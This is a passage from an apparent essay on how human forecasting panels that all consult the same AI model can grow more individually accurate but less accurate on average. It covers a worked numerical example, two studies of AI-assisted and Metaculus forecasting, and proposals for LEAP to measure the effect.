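Consulting the same model can also make each member of a human panel more accurate but the panel's average less accurate. In the earlier panel of 300, members typically miss by 20 points and their errors correlate at 0.2. Suppose they all consult one model, which also typically misses by 20 points but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, and each member moves halfway toward its answer. A member's typical miss falls from 20 to 14.1 points, but the error correlation rises to 0.6 and the typical miss of the panel's average rises from 9.0 to 11.0 points.

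In this example, a better model would also improve the panel's average if it typically missed by less than about 15.6 points. Organizers could also ask experts to answer without the model and then add its forecast once at the end. Even with the original model, giving its forecast 17 percent of the weight would reduce the panel's typical miss to 8.2 points.

Evidence on real forecasters is scarce. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes an experiment in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers instructed the assistant to be overconfident. This improvement in individual accuracy doesn't show whether the forecasters' errors became more alike.

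*The Oracle's Fingerprint* looks for such an effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd moved toward the models' answers, but mostly because both were moving toward the truth. After adjusting for that, the paper finds that the crowd moved only 2.3 percent of the distance to the models' forecasts, which is statistically indistinguishable from no movement. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. Its later crowd forecasts also date from February 2023, before anyone could consult the models they are compared with. The study therefore reveals little about panelists in 2026.

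Nobody appears to have published how many members of AI risk panels consult models, or which models they use. LEAP could ask its panelists. It could also have a random half of them answer some short-term questions before consulting any model, then compare how strongly errors correlate within each half once the questions resolve.
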